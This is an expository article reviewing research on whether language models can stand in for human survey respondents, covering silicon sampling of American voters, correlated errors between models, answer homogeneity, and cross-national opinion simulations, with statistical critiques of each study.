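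One question is too few to judge a model's general accuracy, so Bang and colleagues averaged over 961 questions from older surveys. They had 16 models estimate the percentage of people choosing each option. The models' estimates were as accurate as surveys of between 6 and 23 respondents, with Claude Fable 5.2 the most accurate. On 250 questions from polls conducted after the models' training, the range was 7 to 49 respondents. These figures are for forecasts, so they do not apply to a chatbot that gives its own judgement. Even the best forecaster's accuracy varied widely between questions, and a tenth of the older questions accounted for half of its squared error.

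### Why ten models are not ten people

An obvious remedy is to ask several companies' models and take the average. This works well if their errors are independent, because some will be too high and others too low. If every pair of models has errors with correlation $r$, then $n$ equally accurate models reduce the error only as much as this number of independent ones would:

$$n_{\text{effective}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

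Ten models with an assumed correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to $10/(1+9\times0.8)$, or about 1.2, independent models. A hundred would be equivalent to just under 1.25, and adding more could never raise the figure above $1/0.8 = 1.25$. If each model were worth 20 respondents, all ten together would be worth about 24.

The correlation of 0.8 is an assumption, and measured values depend on the task. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, and counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority answer of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models gave only as much information as about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would have been expected.

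On survey questions, Bang and colleagues found correlations of 0.68 to 0.81 between the errors of GPT and Claude models of similar strength, so 0.8 is near the top of the measured range. If all 16 models had made unrelated errors, they would together have been worth 207 respondents. The best combination was worth 25, only two more than the best single model.

Agreement between chatbots is therefore poor confirmation. When the strongest model in that study missed by more than five points, the second strongest missed in the same direction 93% of the time. Someone who gets a surprising figure from Claude and checks it with ChatGPT will often get a second figure with the same mistake.

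### Similar answers to open-ended questions

Multiple-choice questions leave little room for variety, so Jiang, Chai and colleagues studied requests with many good answers in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025). They collected 26,000 such requests from real conversations and gave 100 of them to 25 models, 50 times each. To compare the answers, they converted each one into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then calculated how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum.

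Answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Asked for a metaphor about time, most models wrote that time is a river. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when describing iPhone cases. The researchers call this convergence an artificial hivemind.

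The similarity scores in *Artificial Hivemind* are less striking than they look because they are compared with scores for pairs of answers to unrelated requests, which are only 0.1 to 0.2. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison shows only the scale. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. A high score can therefore mean only that two answers are about the same subject in the same style. Even so, pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as these did.

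Schaeffer and colleagues also counted the metaphors directly. In 750 answers from 15 newer models, 80.5% used a river as a metaphor for time, so the answers do concentrate on one metaphor. But nobody knows how many people would write the same thing, and the river is among the oldest human metaphors for time. The researchers tried to collect human answers online but didn't use them as a baseline, because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

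*Artificial Hivemind* is therefore at most supporting evidence about public opinion. It shows that switching to another company's chatbot may add little variety, but it doesn't show that people's answers would have been more varied. The evidence that chatbots leave out disagreement found among people comes from Many Labs 2 and the Reddit dilemmas, where researchers had human answers to compare.

### Reasons without frequencies

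Chatbots usually give reasons with their judgements, and a good reason can be more convincing than a percentage. Suppose a chatbot's answer supports the congestion fee from the first section because it would reduce pollution. That answer shows that the argument exists and how someone might put it, but not whether 5% or 50% of the fee's supporters would mention pollution. A pollster finds out by asking supporters for their reasons and counting how many mention it.

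Russo and colleagues did such a count for the Reddit dilemmas, sorting the values mentioned in people's and models' explanations into 60 categories. The ten most common values made up 81.6% of the models' mentions and 35.2% of people's. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of mentions by models and 5.5% by people. Nine of the top ten values were the same for both, so any single explanation from a model would have looked ordinary. But across all their explanations, the models overused common reasons and left out many rarer ones. The gap is large, though some of it may have arisen because the models read shortened retellings of the posts.

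A model's explanation may also have little to do with why it gave an answer. In the rerun of the Many Labs studies, the order of the options largely determined whether GPT-3.5 called itself liberal or conservative. It then gave somewhat more liberal answers about moral values in runs where it had picked "liberal" than in runs where it had picked "conservative". Park and colleagues call this after-the-fact rationalisation. One would expect it from a program that continues text, because a liberal answer fits better after the word "liberal". A researcher who read only the later answers could mistake an effect of option order for a coherent outlook.

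A chatbot's explanation can sound human without showing that the chatbot can stand in for a human research subject. Scientific American's *Can AI Replace Human Research Participants?* describes a study in which GPT-3 wrote accounts of experiencing video games as art. Readers judged them more humanlike than accounts written by people.

### What one model can still contribute

A model's answers can help researchers prepare for a study even if they are poor evidence about people. Dillion and colleagues suggest using models to try out half-formed ideas and draft questions. Grossmann and colleagues say that, at a minimum, simulated participants could generate hypotheses for researchers to confirm with real people. Anthis and colleagues consider simulations ready for pilot studies, where finding an interesting possibility can matter more than avoiding false positives.

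The best evidence for using a chatbot as a research subject comes from a 2024 study by Hewitt and colleagues, in which GPT-4 predicted most of the variation in the size of the effects across 70 experiments with representative American samples. A campaign that has twenty possible messages but can afford to test only five could reasonably use such predictions to choose the five. The predictions concern differences between averages, so they would not show how divided people are about any message.

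*AI language models cannot replace human research participants* (Harding and colleagues, 2024) is a direct response to Dillion and colleagues. As Schröder and colleagues summarise the argument, even a model that was nearly always right would need validation with human data, and a researcher who has that data could simply use it. This is a strong objection to reporting a model's answers as findings, but a much weaker one to using a model to choose hypotheses, because the human study comes afterwards anyway.

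Models are also useful for collecting arguments, since a good argument is worth having even if few people hold it, but the list may be incomplete. Schaeffer and colleagues found that asking for startling or unusual metaphors reduced the most common idea's share of the answers they could classify from 48% to about 35%, but did not significantly increase the number of distinct ideas. A survey writer who takes answer options from a chatbot should therefore also ask some people an open-ended question and keep an "other" box.

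Testing draft questions on a chatbot calls for the same caution. A chatbot can point out that "Should the city charge drivers and spend the money on buses?" asks two things at once. It may be worse at predicting how people will react to a small change in wording, which is often the purpose of a pilot survey. In Schröder and colleagues' test, GPT-4o-mini missed the difference between shaming an elder and shaving one, which a dozen volunteers would probably have caught.

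## Simulated American voters, 2022 to 2024

One chatbot's answer leaves out most of the disagreement that surveys measure. An obvious remedy is to have the model answer as a different person each time. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) made the strongest early case for this in *Out of One, Many*, using GPT-3, a base model that OpenAI released in 2020. Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) document the closest test of this approach, which used the ChatGPT of 2023, in *Supporting Information for Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*. Both teams compared simulated respondents with real ones from the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of American voters. Newer models have since replaced both models. The section "Simulated polls in the news and the 2026 tests against real surveys" covers current ones.

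### Many biases in one model

Argyle and colleagues argue that GPT-3 has many biases, some for and some against any given group, although people usually describe a model's bias as a single lean. They also argue that a description of a person can elicit the matching bias. For example, a text that opens with a conservative churchgoer introducing himself tends to continue differently from one that opens with a liberal student.

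The researchers call the quality they are looking for algorithmic fidelity. They define it as the degree to which the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social circumstances in a model mirror those in a range of human groups. They propose four tests:

- People cannot tell the model's answers from human ones.
- Readers can work out the described person's background from the answer.
- The answer follows naturally from the description.
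- Answers, backgrounds and behaviour go together as they do among people.

They set no minimum scores and ask for repeated evidence across many groups and surveys. Their claim is about groups, and they do not expect GPT-3 to simulate any particular individual.

Their method, silicon sampling, starts with a real survey. The researchers rewrite each respondent's recorded background, such as race, age and party, as a few first-person sentences. They follow these with the start of an answer, such as "In 2016, I voted for", and record how GPT-3 continues. Then they add up the results for all respondents.

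Using real respondents is meant to correct for the fact that people who write on the internet are not a cross-section of voters. If $V$ is a vote and $B$ a background, the overall vote depends on how each kind of person votes, $P(V\mid B)$, and on how common each kind of person is, $P(B)$. Silicon sampling takes only the first from the model and the second from the survey:

$$P(V)=\sum_B P_{\text{model}}(V\mid B)\;P_{\text{survey}}(B)$$

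Suppose 60% of voters have no degree and 55% of them vote Republican, while 40% of voters have a degree and 40% of them vote Republican. The Republican share is $0.6\times55+0.4\times40$, or 49%. Now suppose a model reproduces each group's vote shares exactly, but people with degrees wrote 70% of its training text. Without a description of a voter, it might put the Republican share at $0.3\times55+0.7\times40$, or 44.5%. Giving it voter descriptions in the survey's proportions brings the figure back to 49%.

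The correction fixes the mix of people and nothing else. If the model is wrong about how a group votes, the error goes straight into the result, as these invented models show:

| | Voters without a degree | Voters with a degree | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real Republican vote | 55% | 40% | 49% |
| Model that is 10 points too high for both groups | 65% | 50% | 59% |
| Model whose errors cancel | 65% | 25% | 49% |

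The model in the last row gets the total exactly right but is wrong about both groups, and it gives a gap of 40 points between them instead of 15. A correct total is therefore weak evidence that $P(V\mid B)$ is correct. Errors within groups can also have the same source as the original problem, because voters without a degree who post about politics may think differently from those who never do, and a description that mentions only education does not distinguish them.

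### Four words about each party

The first of Argyle and colleagues' three studies used a survey that had asked Americans for four words describing Republicans and four describing Democrats. The researchers gave GPT-3 the backgrounds of 2,107 of these people and had it write both lists as if it were each person. Answering as a young, upper-class white man who was a strong Republican, GPT-3 described Democrats as "Liberal", "Socialist", "Communist" and "Atheist".

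The researchers then recruited 2,873 people online to judge 7,675 lists without knowing where each came from. The judges thought a person had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's, a difference that chance could easily explain. They also guessed the party of each list's supposed writer, and were right for 60.1% of the human lists and 52.8% of GPT-3's. Random guesses would have been right a third of the time.

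Passing for human is an easy test here, because a judge has only four words to go on. The judges attributed nearly 40% of the human lists to a computer. Comparing the lists' content is more useful. After adjustment for who the writers were, judges saw personality traits in 72.3% of human lists and 66.5% of GPT-3's, and they called 39.8% of the human lists and 41.0% of GPT-3's extreme. So, at a cost of $29, GPT-3's lists as a whole roughly resembled the human ones.

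### Votes in three elections

The second study is the closest to a poll. The researchers described ANES respondents from 2012, 2016 and 2020 to GPT-3 using up to ten details, including race, gender, age, churchgoing, party and ideology. They then compared the probabilities it gave the two main candidates and ignored everything else it might have written.

To compare individual votes, the researchers counted any probability above 50% as a vote for the Republican. They then calculated a tetrachoric correlation, which assumes that each yes-or-no answer comes from an underlying scale, such as how Republican somebody feels, and estimates how strongly the two scales correlate.

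| | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican share, GPT-3 | 39.1% | 43.2% | 47.2% |
| Republican share, ANES | 40.4% | 47.7% | 41.2% |
| Correlation, everyone | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Correlation, strong partisans | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Correlation, independents | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Votes that agreed, independents | 59% | 62% | 53% |

GPT-3's shares are off by 1.3 points for 2012, 4.5 for 2016 and 6.0 for 2020. Those errors are respectable for a language model, but they would mislead anyone interested in how the vote changed. In GPT-3's figures, Trump gained four points between 2016 and 2020, while among ANES respondents he lost 6.5. The two years are not perfectly comparable, because the researchers did not yet have two of the ten details for 2020. Still, 2020 is the fairest of the three tests. GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so it could have included reports of how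 different groups voted in 2012 and 2016, but not in 2020.

The correlations are very high in large part because the descriptions included party and ideology, and most strong Democrats vote for the Democrat. When the researchers removed details from the descriptions, party was the most useful detail, although the full description did better than any single one. A model with 6 billion parameters came close to GPT-3, which has 175 billion, so the task probably did not need much knowledge of people. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) makes the related objection that these checks cover only certain broad levels, such as overall vote by party.

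Agreement can also be high simply because nearly everyone in a group votes the same way. GPT-3's votes matched those of 97% of Black respondents in 2012, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was only 0.31. Those two figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 96% agreement.

GPT-3 did little better than a coin toss at predicting the 2020 votes of independents who lean towards neither party. Argyle and colleagues reply that political scientists also find this group hard to predict, since its members are the most conflicted about the two parties and the least interested in politics. That partly excuses GPT-3, but the weakness still limits its use for polling, because a campaign can guess how strong partisans will vote without a survey or a language model and pays for polls largely to learn about everyone else.

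### Associations between survey answers

In the third study, Argyle and colleagues checked whether GPT-3 could reproduce how people's answers to different questions are related. They wrote out a 2016 ANES respondent's answers as an interview, left one question for GPT-3 to answer, and repeated this for each of a dozen questions about subjects such as education, churchgoing, ideology and vote. For each pair of questions they calculated Cramér's V, which measures association from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). GPT-3's values averaged 0.026 lower than the human ones, a match they call "a stunning correspondence".

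The match is looser than that average suggests, because errors in opposite directions cancel. The pairs that involve age also match almost automatically. Cramér's V is higher when an item has many categories, and ages from 18 to 90 make 73. With the 1,782 respondents in the analysis, even an item unrelated to age would have a V of about $\sqrt{72/1782}$, or 0.20, and the human values for age are all between 0.18 and 0.25. Without the age pairs, the human associations in the published tables average 0.15, and GPT-3's differ from them by 0.06 on average. GPT-3 reproduced much of the link between party and vote (0.37, against 0.48 among people) but little of the link between ideology and churchgoing when it predicted who goes to church (0.07, against 0.28).

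GPT-3 did much worse on how many people gave each answer, which Cramér's V is designed to disregard:

| | ANES respondents | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Voted for neither Trump nor Clinton (share of voters) | 8% | 52% |
| Male | 48% | 76% |
| White | 80% | 97% |
| Has a graduate degree | 20% | 0.2% |

The researchers had expected the simulated distribution of answers to match the human one, given enough respondents, but on these items it clearly did not. The second study avoided the problem with third candidates because it counted only the two main ones. So even with the same model and election, whether GPT-3 seemed to simulate voters accurately depended on how the researchers posed the question.

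Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models to simulate human data*, measured how much such choices matter by rerunning the third study in 66 ways. The correlation between the human and simulated patterns of association ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, and a researcher could have defended the set-up behind either result.

In another test, Cummins simulated 85 people who had filled in two psychological questionnaires, using 252 combinations of model, randomness setting, personal details and question format. Scores on the two questionnaires had a correlation of 0.26 among the real people, while the simulated correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. The most accurate combination gave 0.24, but raising its randomness setting changed the correlation to −0.18, and lowering the setting slightly changed it to 0.00.

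Eighty-five people are too few to estimate a correlation precisely, so Cummins tested how well half of the human sample predicted the other half. The typical error was 0.24, about the same as the simulations' 0.26, so on this measure the simulations were about as accurate as a very small survey. But the set-up that most often beat the human benchmark used no personal details, even though the method depends on them. It is also hard to see how a researcher without human data could have known which set-up to choose.

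### ChatGPT's ratings of sixteen groups

Bisbee and colleagues tested ChatGPT on feeling thermometers, which ask people to rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) and so leave more room for error than a vote. They gave ChatGPT descriptions of 7,530 ANES respondents from 2016 and 2020, again including party and ideology, and had it answer as each respondent 30 times. Each time, it rated 16 groups, including the two parties, Muslims, Christians, immigrants and women, producing about 3.6 million ratings in total.

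The overall averages were fairly close. ChatGPT put the groups in largely the right order, and every simulated average fell within one standard deviation of the human one. That is a loose test, since one standard deviation on these questions is around 20 degrees, but the averages alone gave no reason to suspect a serious problem.

Simulated ratings varied only about 40% as much as human ones, even with ChatGPT's randomness at its highest workable setting. Higher settings produced gibberish or unusable tables.

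Simulated partisans were also too hostile. Simulated Democrats liked liberals more and conservatives less than real Democrats did, and simulated Republicans were similarly extreme. The errors were often 10 to 20 degrees, but they partly cancelled out in the overall averages, much as the last model's errors did in the education example.

People tend to overestimate how extreme the other party's supporters are, so ChatGPT might have been reproducing that mistake. The prompt began "You are", which could have led it to write what people imagine a Republican thinks. Bisbee and colleagues tested this by changing the description to "I am". The exaggeration shrank, but the average error grew for every group except liberals and Muslims. They also tried Falcon, an open model, and its simulated partisans were less hostile than real ones. Researchers therefore can't correct the results by assuming that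 simulated voters are always too polarised.

### A study with 33 people

Argyle and colleagues had suggested using simulated respondents to prepare studies of real people. Part of that preparation is calculating how many people to recruit, and Bisbee and colleagues show how this calculation goes wrong when the simulated answers vary too little.

Their example is a study of whether partisans' preference for their own party has grown since 2012, when they rated it 47.4 degrees above the other one. To have a 99% chance of detecting a change of size $d$ when individual answers have a standard deviation of $s$, a researcher needs roughly

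$$n\approx(1.96+2.33)^2\left(\frac{s}{d}\right)^2$$

people. The 1.96 comes from the usual 95% significance test and the 2.33 from the 99% chance of success. In the ANES data the change was 7.8 degrees and the standard deviation 31.4, which gives about 298 people. In ChatGPT's data the change was 12.5 and the standard deviation 16.1, which gives about 31. The researchers' exact figures are 299 and 33.

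The narrow spread alone makes the estimated sample size almost four times too small, and the exaggerated change makes it about two and a half times smaller again. By the same arithmetic, a study that trusted ChatGPT and recruited 33 people would have roughly a 30% chance of detecting the real change instead of 99%. The researcher would probably miss it and might wrongly conclude that partisan feeling had not changed.

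### Relationships between traits and feelings

Political scientists often care less about average ratings than about how ratings vary with traits such as age. They use regression to estimate how much a rating changes with one trait among people who are alike in the others. Bisbee and colleagues ran the same 22 regressions on the human and the simulated ratings. Of the coefficients, 48% differed significantly between the two, and 32% of those, or about 15% of the total, had the opposite sign, meaning the simulated data got the direction of the relationship wrong.

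The 48% is less serious than it sounds, because with thousands of respondents even a modest difference is statistically significant. Some of these coefficients would have led to the same conclusion as the human data. The coefficients for ideology were mostly close to the human ones, and those for party had the right sign but were often too strong. The errors in sign are more serious, although some may involve relationships that are weak in both sets of data.

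Before other differences are accounted for, older people, for example, feel warmer towards the Republican Party and cooler towards the Democratic Party in both the human and the simulated data. But older people also differ in income, marriage and ideology. Once the regression accounts for such differences, the human data show no relationship with age in 2016 and, if anything, slightly warmer feelings towards Democrats among older people in 2020. The simulated older people were still cooler towards Democrats. ChatGPT had applied a familiar generalisation about older voters to people whose ideology and party it had already been given.

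The narrow spread also makes weak relationships look certain. In the 2020 ANES data, registered and unregistered voters differed significantly in their feelings towards one of the 11 groups in the regressions. In the simulated data they differed significantly on nine, so a researcher relying on the simulation could report eight differences that the survey data do not support.

### The same prompt in April and July

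Bisbee and colleagues ran a simpler version of their prompt in April, June and July 2023. OpenAI updated the model on 25 June. The June ratings were close to April's, but in July 48% of ratings were higher than in April and 27% were lower, some by as much as 50 degrees. The ratings that had been lowest rose the most.

Within each group of Democrats, Independents and Republicans, simulated people's April ratings had almost no correlation with their July ratings. The update preserved little beyond the difference between the parties.

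The change also affected the paper's original main finding, that ChatGPT exaggerated the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties by a factor of about 6.5. Later runs gave weaker and less consistent evidence for this, so the researchers moved the result out of the main paper. If they had published in May, other researchers would have had trouble reproducing the finding, and nobody could have said whether the first team had made a mistake or OpenAI had changed the model. Bisbee and colleagues suspect that further human-feedback training softened the coldest answers, but outsiders cannot confirm this.

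A model with published weights avoids this problem because anyone can keep a copy and repeat the simulation, so the researchers tried Falcon. The run took 59 hours of rented computing and cost $265.50. Falcon often failed to give a number, and it answered one thermometer question with the beginning of a web link. Its results were also no more accurate than ChatGPT's. 49% of its coefficients differed significantly from the human ones, and 36% of those had the opposite sign.

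### Why the two studies disagree

The two teams' findings differ partly because they measured different things. A vote between two candidates has only two outcomes, so if the overall share is about right, the spread must be too. For a share $p$, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.495 for GPT-3's 43.2% and 0.499 for the real 47.7%. Argyle and colleagues' vote study therefore could not have revealed the lack of variety that Bisbee and colleagues found on a scale from 0 to 100.

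Their study of associations could not have revealed a reversed relationship either, because Cramér's V has no sign. Suppose half of a sample goes to church, and 60% of churchgoers and 40% of the others vote Republican. Cramér's V is 0.2, and it would still be 0.2 if a model swapped the two percentages. Cramér's V also compares only two items at a time, whereas Bisbee and colleagues' regressions held the other traits constant. In the age example, the simple relationship had the right direction, but the one with the other traits held constant did not. A simulated sample can also have the correct relationships and still lack whole answer profiles, a problem discussed in "Kinds of people missing from simulated samples".

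The studies agree more about the role of party and ideology than their conclusions suggest. Both teams included this information in their descriptions of voters, and both found that the match with real voters depended mostly on it. When Bisbee and colleagues used the full description, a 10-degree difference between two real ratings went with a difference of about 6 degrees between the simulated ones. When they gave only age, race, gender, marital status, education and income, that fell to 0.9 degrees. Simulated voters with no stated politics are therefore close to useless for this purpose, at least with this model. This is a problem for simulating a new population, because the natural source of descriptions is a census, which does not record anyone's party.

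Another difference is that Argyle and colleagues used a base model and Bisbee and colleagues used a chat model. In the experiment described earlier, Grief-Albert and colleagues found that further training makes a model's simulated respondents answer more alike, so the chat training may explain some of the narrow spread. Neither team tested this by giving a base model the thermometer questions. In *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research*, Lyman, Hepner and colleagues (2025), who include several members of Argyle's team, compared six open models with and without such training. They argue that the choice between them matters for silicon sampling.

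Bisbee and colleagues repeated the thermometer questions about the parties and ideological groups with GPT-4, a more capable chat model, and saw no clear improvement. Its ratings tracked the human ones slightly less closely than the older model's did.

The narrow spread may come partly from asking the model for a number. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a method that has the model reply in its own words, then finds the point on the scale that the reply most resembles. The software firm PyMC Labs developed the method with Colgate-Palmolive. In 57 surveys about personal-care products, it gave realistic distributions and ranked the products about 90% as reliably as repeating the survey with people would. These products are a less divisive subject than immigration, so the result may not carry over to politics. The same paper cites a review of 25 studies of simulated respondents,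 which found good matches for some outcomes and distorted groups in others.

### Checking simulated answers against human ones

Argyle and colleagues wrote that researchers should first establish a model's fidelity for the subject and groups in question, and could then use it before, or even without, collecting human data. But it is hard to know how far a successful check extends. Within one study, GPT-3 passed the check for votes but failed it for independents. A later paper, *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), makes validating the model's output central to any conclusion about people.

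*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes exploratory research, which looks for ideas, from confirmatory research, which tests them. Many teams try to make simulated people interchangeable with real ones by improving the prompt or training the model further. That may be good enough for finding ideas, but it is risky for testing them, because a researcher who keeps adjusting the prompt can end up with almost any answer, as Cummins's 66 versions of one analysis show.

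Another approach is to estimate how wrong the simulated answers are. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) tests this on Bisbee and colleagues' simulated ratings. It treats each party's ratings of each group as a separate task, such as Democrats' feelings towards Christians. The method depends on the tasks being exchangeable, which means roughly that the model's error on a new task resembles its errors on tasks where the human answer is known.

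That assumption is reasonable for one more group on the same thermometer, but much less safe for a new kind of question. Bisbee and colleagues also had ChatGPT answer as Americans in a 2016 survey about the government's role in the economy, this time without telling it anyone's party or ideology. When asked whether the government should finance projects to create jobs, ChatGPT gave the right answer for 92% of the people who did not oppose this and 5% of those who did.

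## Simulated respondents from many countries

The simulated voters in the last section were all American, and most models are trained largely on English text. Simulated respondents would be most useful in countries where surveys are rare, but a model may have been trained on little text from those countries.

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compares one Anthropic chatbot's answers with those of people around the world. Its question set, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 multiple-choice questions from Pew's international surveys and the World Values Survey. The chatbot's default answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. This is probably because its training text was mostly English and its raters were mostly North American,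 though the researchers did not test this explanation.

The chatbot's answers could be far from even those of the closest country. When the researchers asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the chatbot gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%. In the surveys, 41% of Americans, 49% of people in Turkey and 83% of Russians chose it.

The researchers then asked the chatbot how someone from a particular country would respond. Across all the questions, its answers became most similar to those of people in the country named, but some were caricatures. For example, about 31% of Russians called sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable, the same share as among Americans. The chatbot's figure was 0.8% by default and 73.9% when the researchers asked how a Russian would respond. It cited traditional family values and Orthodox Christianity, which people often mention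 when they describe Russia.

Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make the answers most similar to those of people who speak those languages, although prompt language did seem to affect how models described politicians. The two methods could even give opposite answers. When asked in English how someone from Turkey would answer, the chatbot said the government should be able to prevent calls for violent protest, as 57% of people in Turkey did. When the question was translated into Turkish, the chatbot defended free speech.

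### GPT models on a map of 107 countries

Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, tested five OpenAI models on ten questions that political scientists use to place countries on a two-dimensional map. One dimension runs from survival values, such as economic security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance of diversity. The other runs from traditional to secular values. The researchers placed each model on the map and measured its straight-line distance to each of 107 countries and territories.

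The researchers first told the models to answer as "an average human being", then as one born and living in a named country. The table shows some results for GPT-4o, the newest model they tested.

| | Distance, no country named | Distance, country named |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 4.10 | 0.36 |
| Taiwan | 2.40 | 3.94 |
| Switzerland | 0.45 | 2.48 |
| Finland | 0.20 | 2.43 |
| Average of all 107 | 2.42 | 1.57 |

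Naming the country brought GPT-4o's answers closer to those of real people in 71% of the countries, and GPT-4-turbo's in 81%. The oddest result was for Finland. GPT-4o almost exactly matched Finnish answers when asked to respond as an average human being, but was much further off when asked to respond as a Finn. So it could produce the right answers but did not connect them with Finland.

Newer models show a similar pattern. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, found that most of eight models, including GPT-5, were closest to the United States by default. Seven moved closer to a country when the prompt named it. The models had trouble with Japan and China, even though two came from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) reports that even when the prompt names a country, the answers fall short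 of that country's real position on the map.

### Adding and removing parts of a persona

A persona usually includes much more than a country, so it is not obvious which details affect the answers. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, tested this with Round 11 of the European Social Survey, an academic survey that asks the same questions across Europe. Wang took 685 respondents from each of 30 countries and built a persona for each person from up to 20 details in their record. Two models with published weights, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, then answered 42 questions on subjects such as trust, immigration and happiness.

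For each question, Wang averaged the simulated answers in each country and correlated the 30 averages with the real ones. A negative correlation means the simulated ranking of countries is roughly the reverse of the real one. The table gives the median correlation across the 42 questions for Qwen, which did better than Llama.

| Details in the persona | Median correlation |
|---|---|
| Gender, age and birth year | −0.03 |
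| Gender, age, birth year and country | 0.52 |
| Country only | 0.52 |
| All 20 details | 0.44 |

The country name alone did as well as any more detailed persona in the table. Adding politics to the short persona slightly lowered the correlation, as did adding education, work and income.

The jump from −0.03 to 0.52 is less dramatic than it looks, because Finns and Bulgarians of the same age and gender have identical short personas, so the model had almost no way to tell their countries apart. Removing the country from an otherwise full persona is a harder test, and it lowered the median from 0.56 to 0.40 on the 29 questions whose numbers run in the usual direction. The remaining details were still partly linked to the country, because school systems and household patterns differ. A simple program could identify the country from them 29% of the time, compared with 3% by guessing.

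Wang also gave every persona a wrong country and left the other details unchanged. On the same 29 questions, the median correlation with the respondents' real countries fell to 0.34, below the 0.40 for personas with no country. The model was therefore using the country name, though the effect was small and its 95% interval only just excluded zero.

If the country name alone had determined the answers, the simulated averages should have matched the countries named. They matched those countries barely better than they matched the respondents' real countries, and the match was well below 0.56. Wang concludes that a country name acts as an assumption about the whole country that personal details do not revise. The wrong-country test fits only part of that conclusion, because something else in the personas evidently kept the answers from following the new name.

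### Number scales without labels

On 11 of the 42 questions, Qwen ranked the countries backwards. One was whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish, with a correlation of −0.82. The survey's scale for this question runs from 1, the strongest agreement, to 5, the strongest disagreement. People taking the survey see a card with those labels, but the model's prompt described the scale only as "Scale: 1-5".

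Suppose the real averages are 1.5 in a tolerant country and 3.5 in a less tolerant one. A model that treats 5, rather than 1, as strong agreement gives $6-x$ instead of $x$, so its averages are 4.5 and 2.5. Its answers still reflect which country is more tolerant, but the correlation with the real averages turns negative. Ten of the 11 backward rankings came from the 13 questions with reversed numbers.

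Wang tested this explanation by asking the model 22 of the questions with and without labels for the two ends of the scale, and with and without the country name. Without labels, adding the country name improved the ranking on ordinary questions and made it worse on reversed ones. With labels, it improved the ranking on every ordinary question and on eight of the ten reversed ones in the main analysis. The results for Llama were similar.

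Adding labels raised the median correlation for full personas on these 22 questions from 0.32 to 0.65. Most of the study's other figures used numbers without labels, so they probably understate how well Qwen can rank countries. The mistake was easy to miss because pooling all the questions and countries gave a correlation of 0.82. That figure is high mainly because scales of different lengths have different averages.

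### An average of neighbouring countries

A researcher can also estimate a country's answers without a language model, by averaging the survey results of other countries in the region. When Wang used this method to rank countries, the median correlation was 0.55, compared with 0.44 for Qwen with full personas, though labelled scales might reverse this result.

The neighbours were clearly better than the model on the level of the answers. Their typical error was 5.6% of the scale, compared with 18% for the model, or about 0.6 and 1.8 points on a scale from 0 to 10. They were closer on 41 of the 42 questions. Misread scales cannot explain the difference, because 29 of the questions had ordinary numbering and the neighbours were closer on at least 28 of those.

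An invented example shows how a model can rank countries perfectly and still lose:

| | Real average | Model | Neighbours' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 3.0 | 5.7 | 3.5 |
| Country B | 4.0 | 6.0 | 3.4 |
| Country C | 5.0 | 6.3 | 5.6 |
| Country D | 6.0 | 6.6 | 5.3 |
| Correlation with real averages | | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Average error | | 1.65 | 0.60 |

The model's figures are too high and too close together, but correlation does not measure either fault. Qwen's answers were also too high on average in all 30 countries, by 0.36 points in Finland and 1.40 in Bulgaria, and the differences between countries were too small, typically 28% of their real size. The neighbours' figures don't have these faults because they come from real people answering on the same scale, and nearby countries often resemble each other.

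The neighbours' average is available only if someone has already asked the question in neighbouring countries. For new questions, Wang accepts models as a rough way to rank countries on topics where earlier rankings proved accurate.

### Individuals within a country

Wang's simulated sample did not show which people within a country are more trusting or more religious, something a sample could do even if it got the country's average wrong. Within countries, the median correlation between a person's answers and those of their simulated counterpart was never above 0.03, whichever model Wang used and whether the prompt told it to answer as the person or to predict the person's answers. When Wang ran the simulation twice, 95% of the variation between simulated people in the same country turned out to be random.

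A regression on age, gender, education, income and left-right position reached 0.21. The comparison favours the regression, because Wang fitted it to the same answers it was predicting. Still, it shows that these details carry some information about people's views, and the model used almost none of it. Labelling the ends of the scale raised the model's score only from 0.01 to 0.08.

Accuracy about a country's averages also did not predict accuracy about its individual respondents. Across the 42 questions, Qwen's averages correlated with the real ones at 0.91 for Switzerland and 0.75 for Israel. For individuals, the correlation was lower in Switzerland (0.01) than in Israel (0.08).

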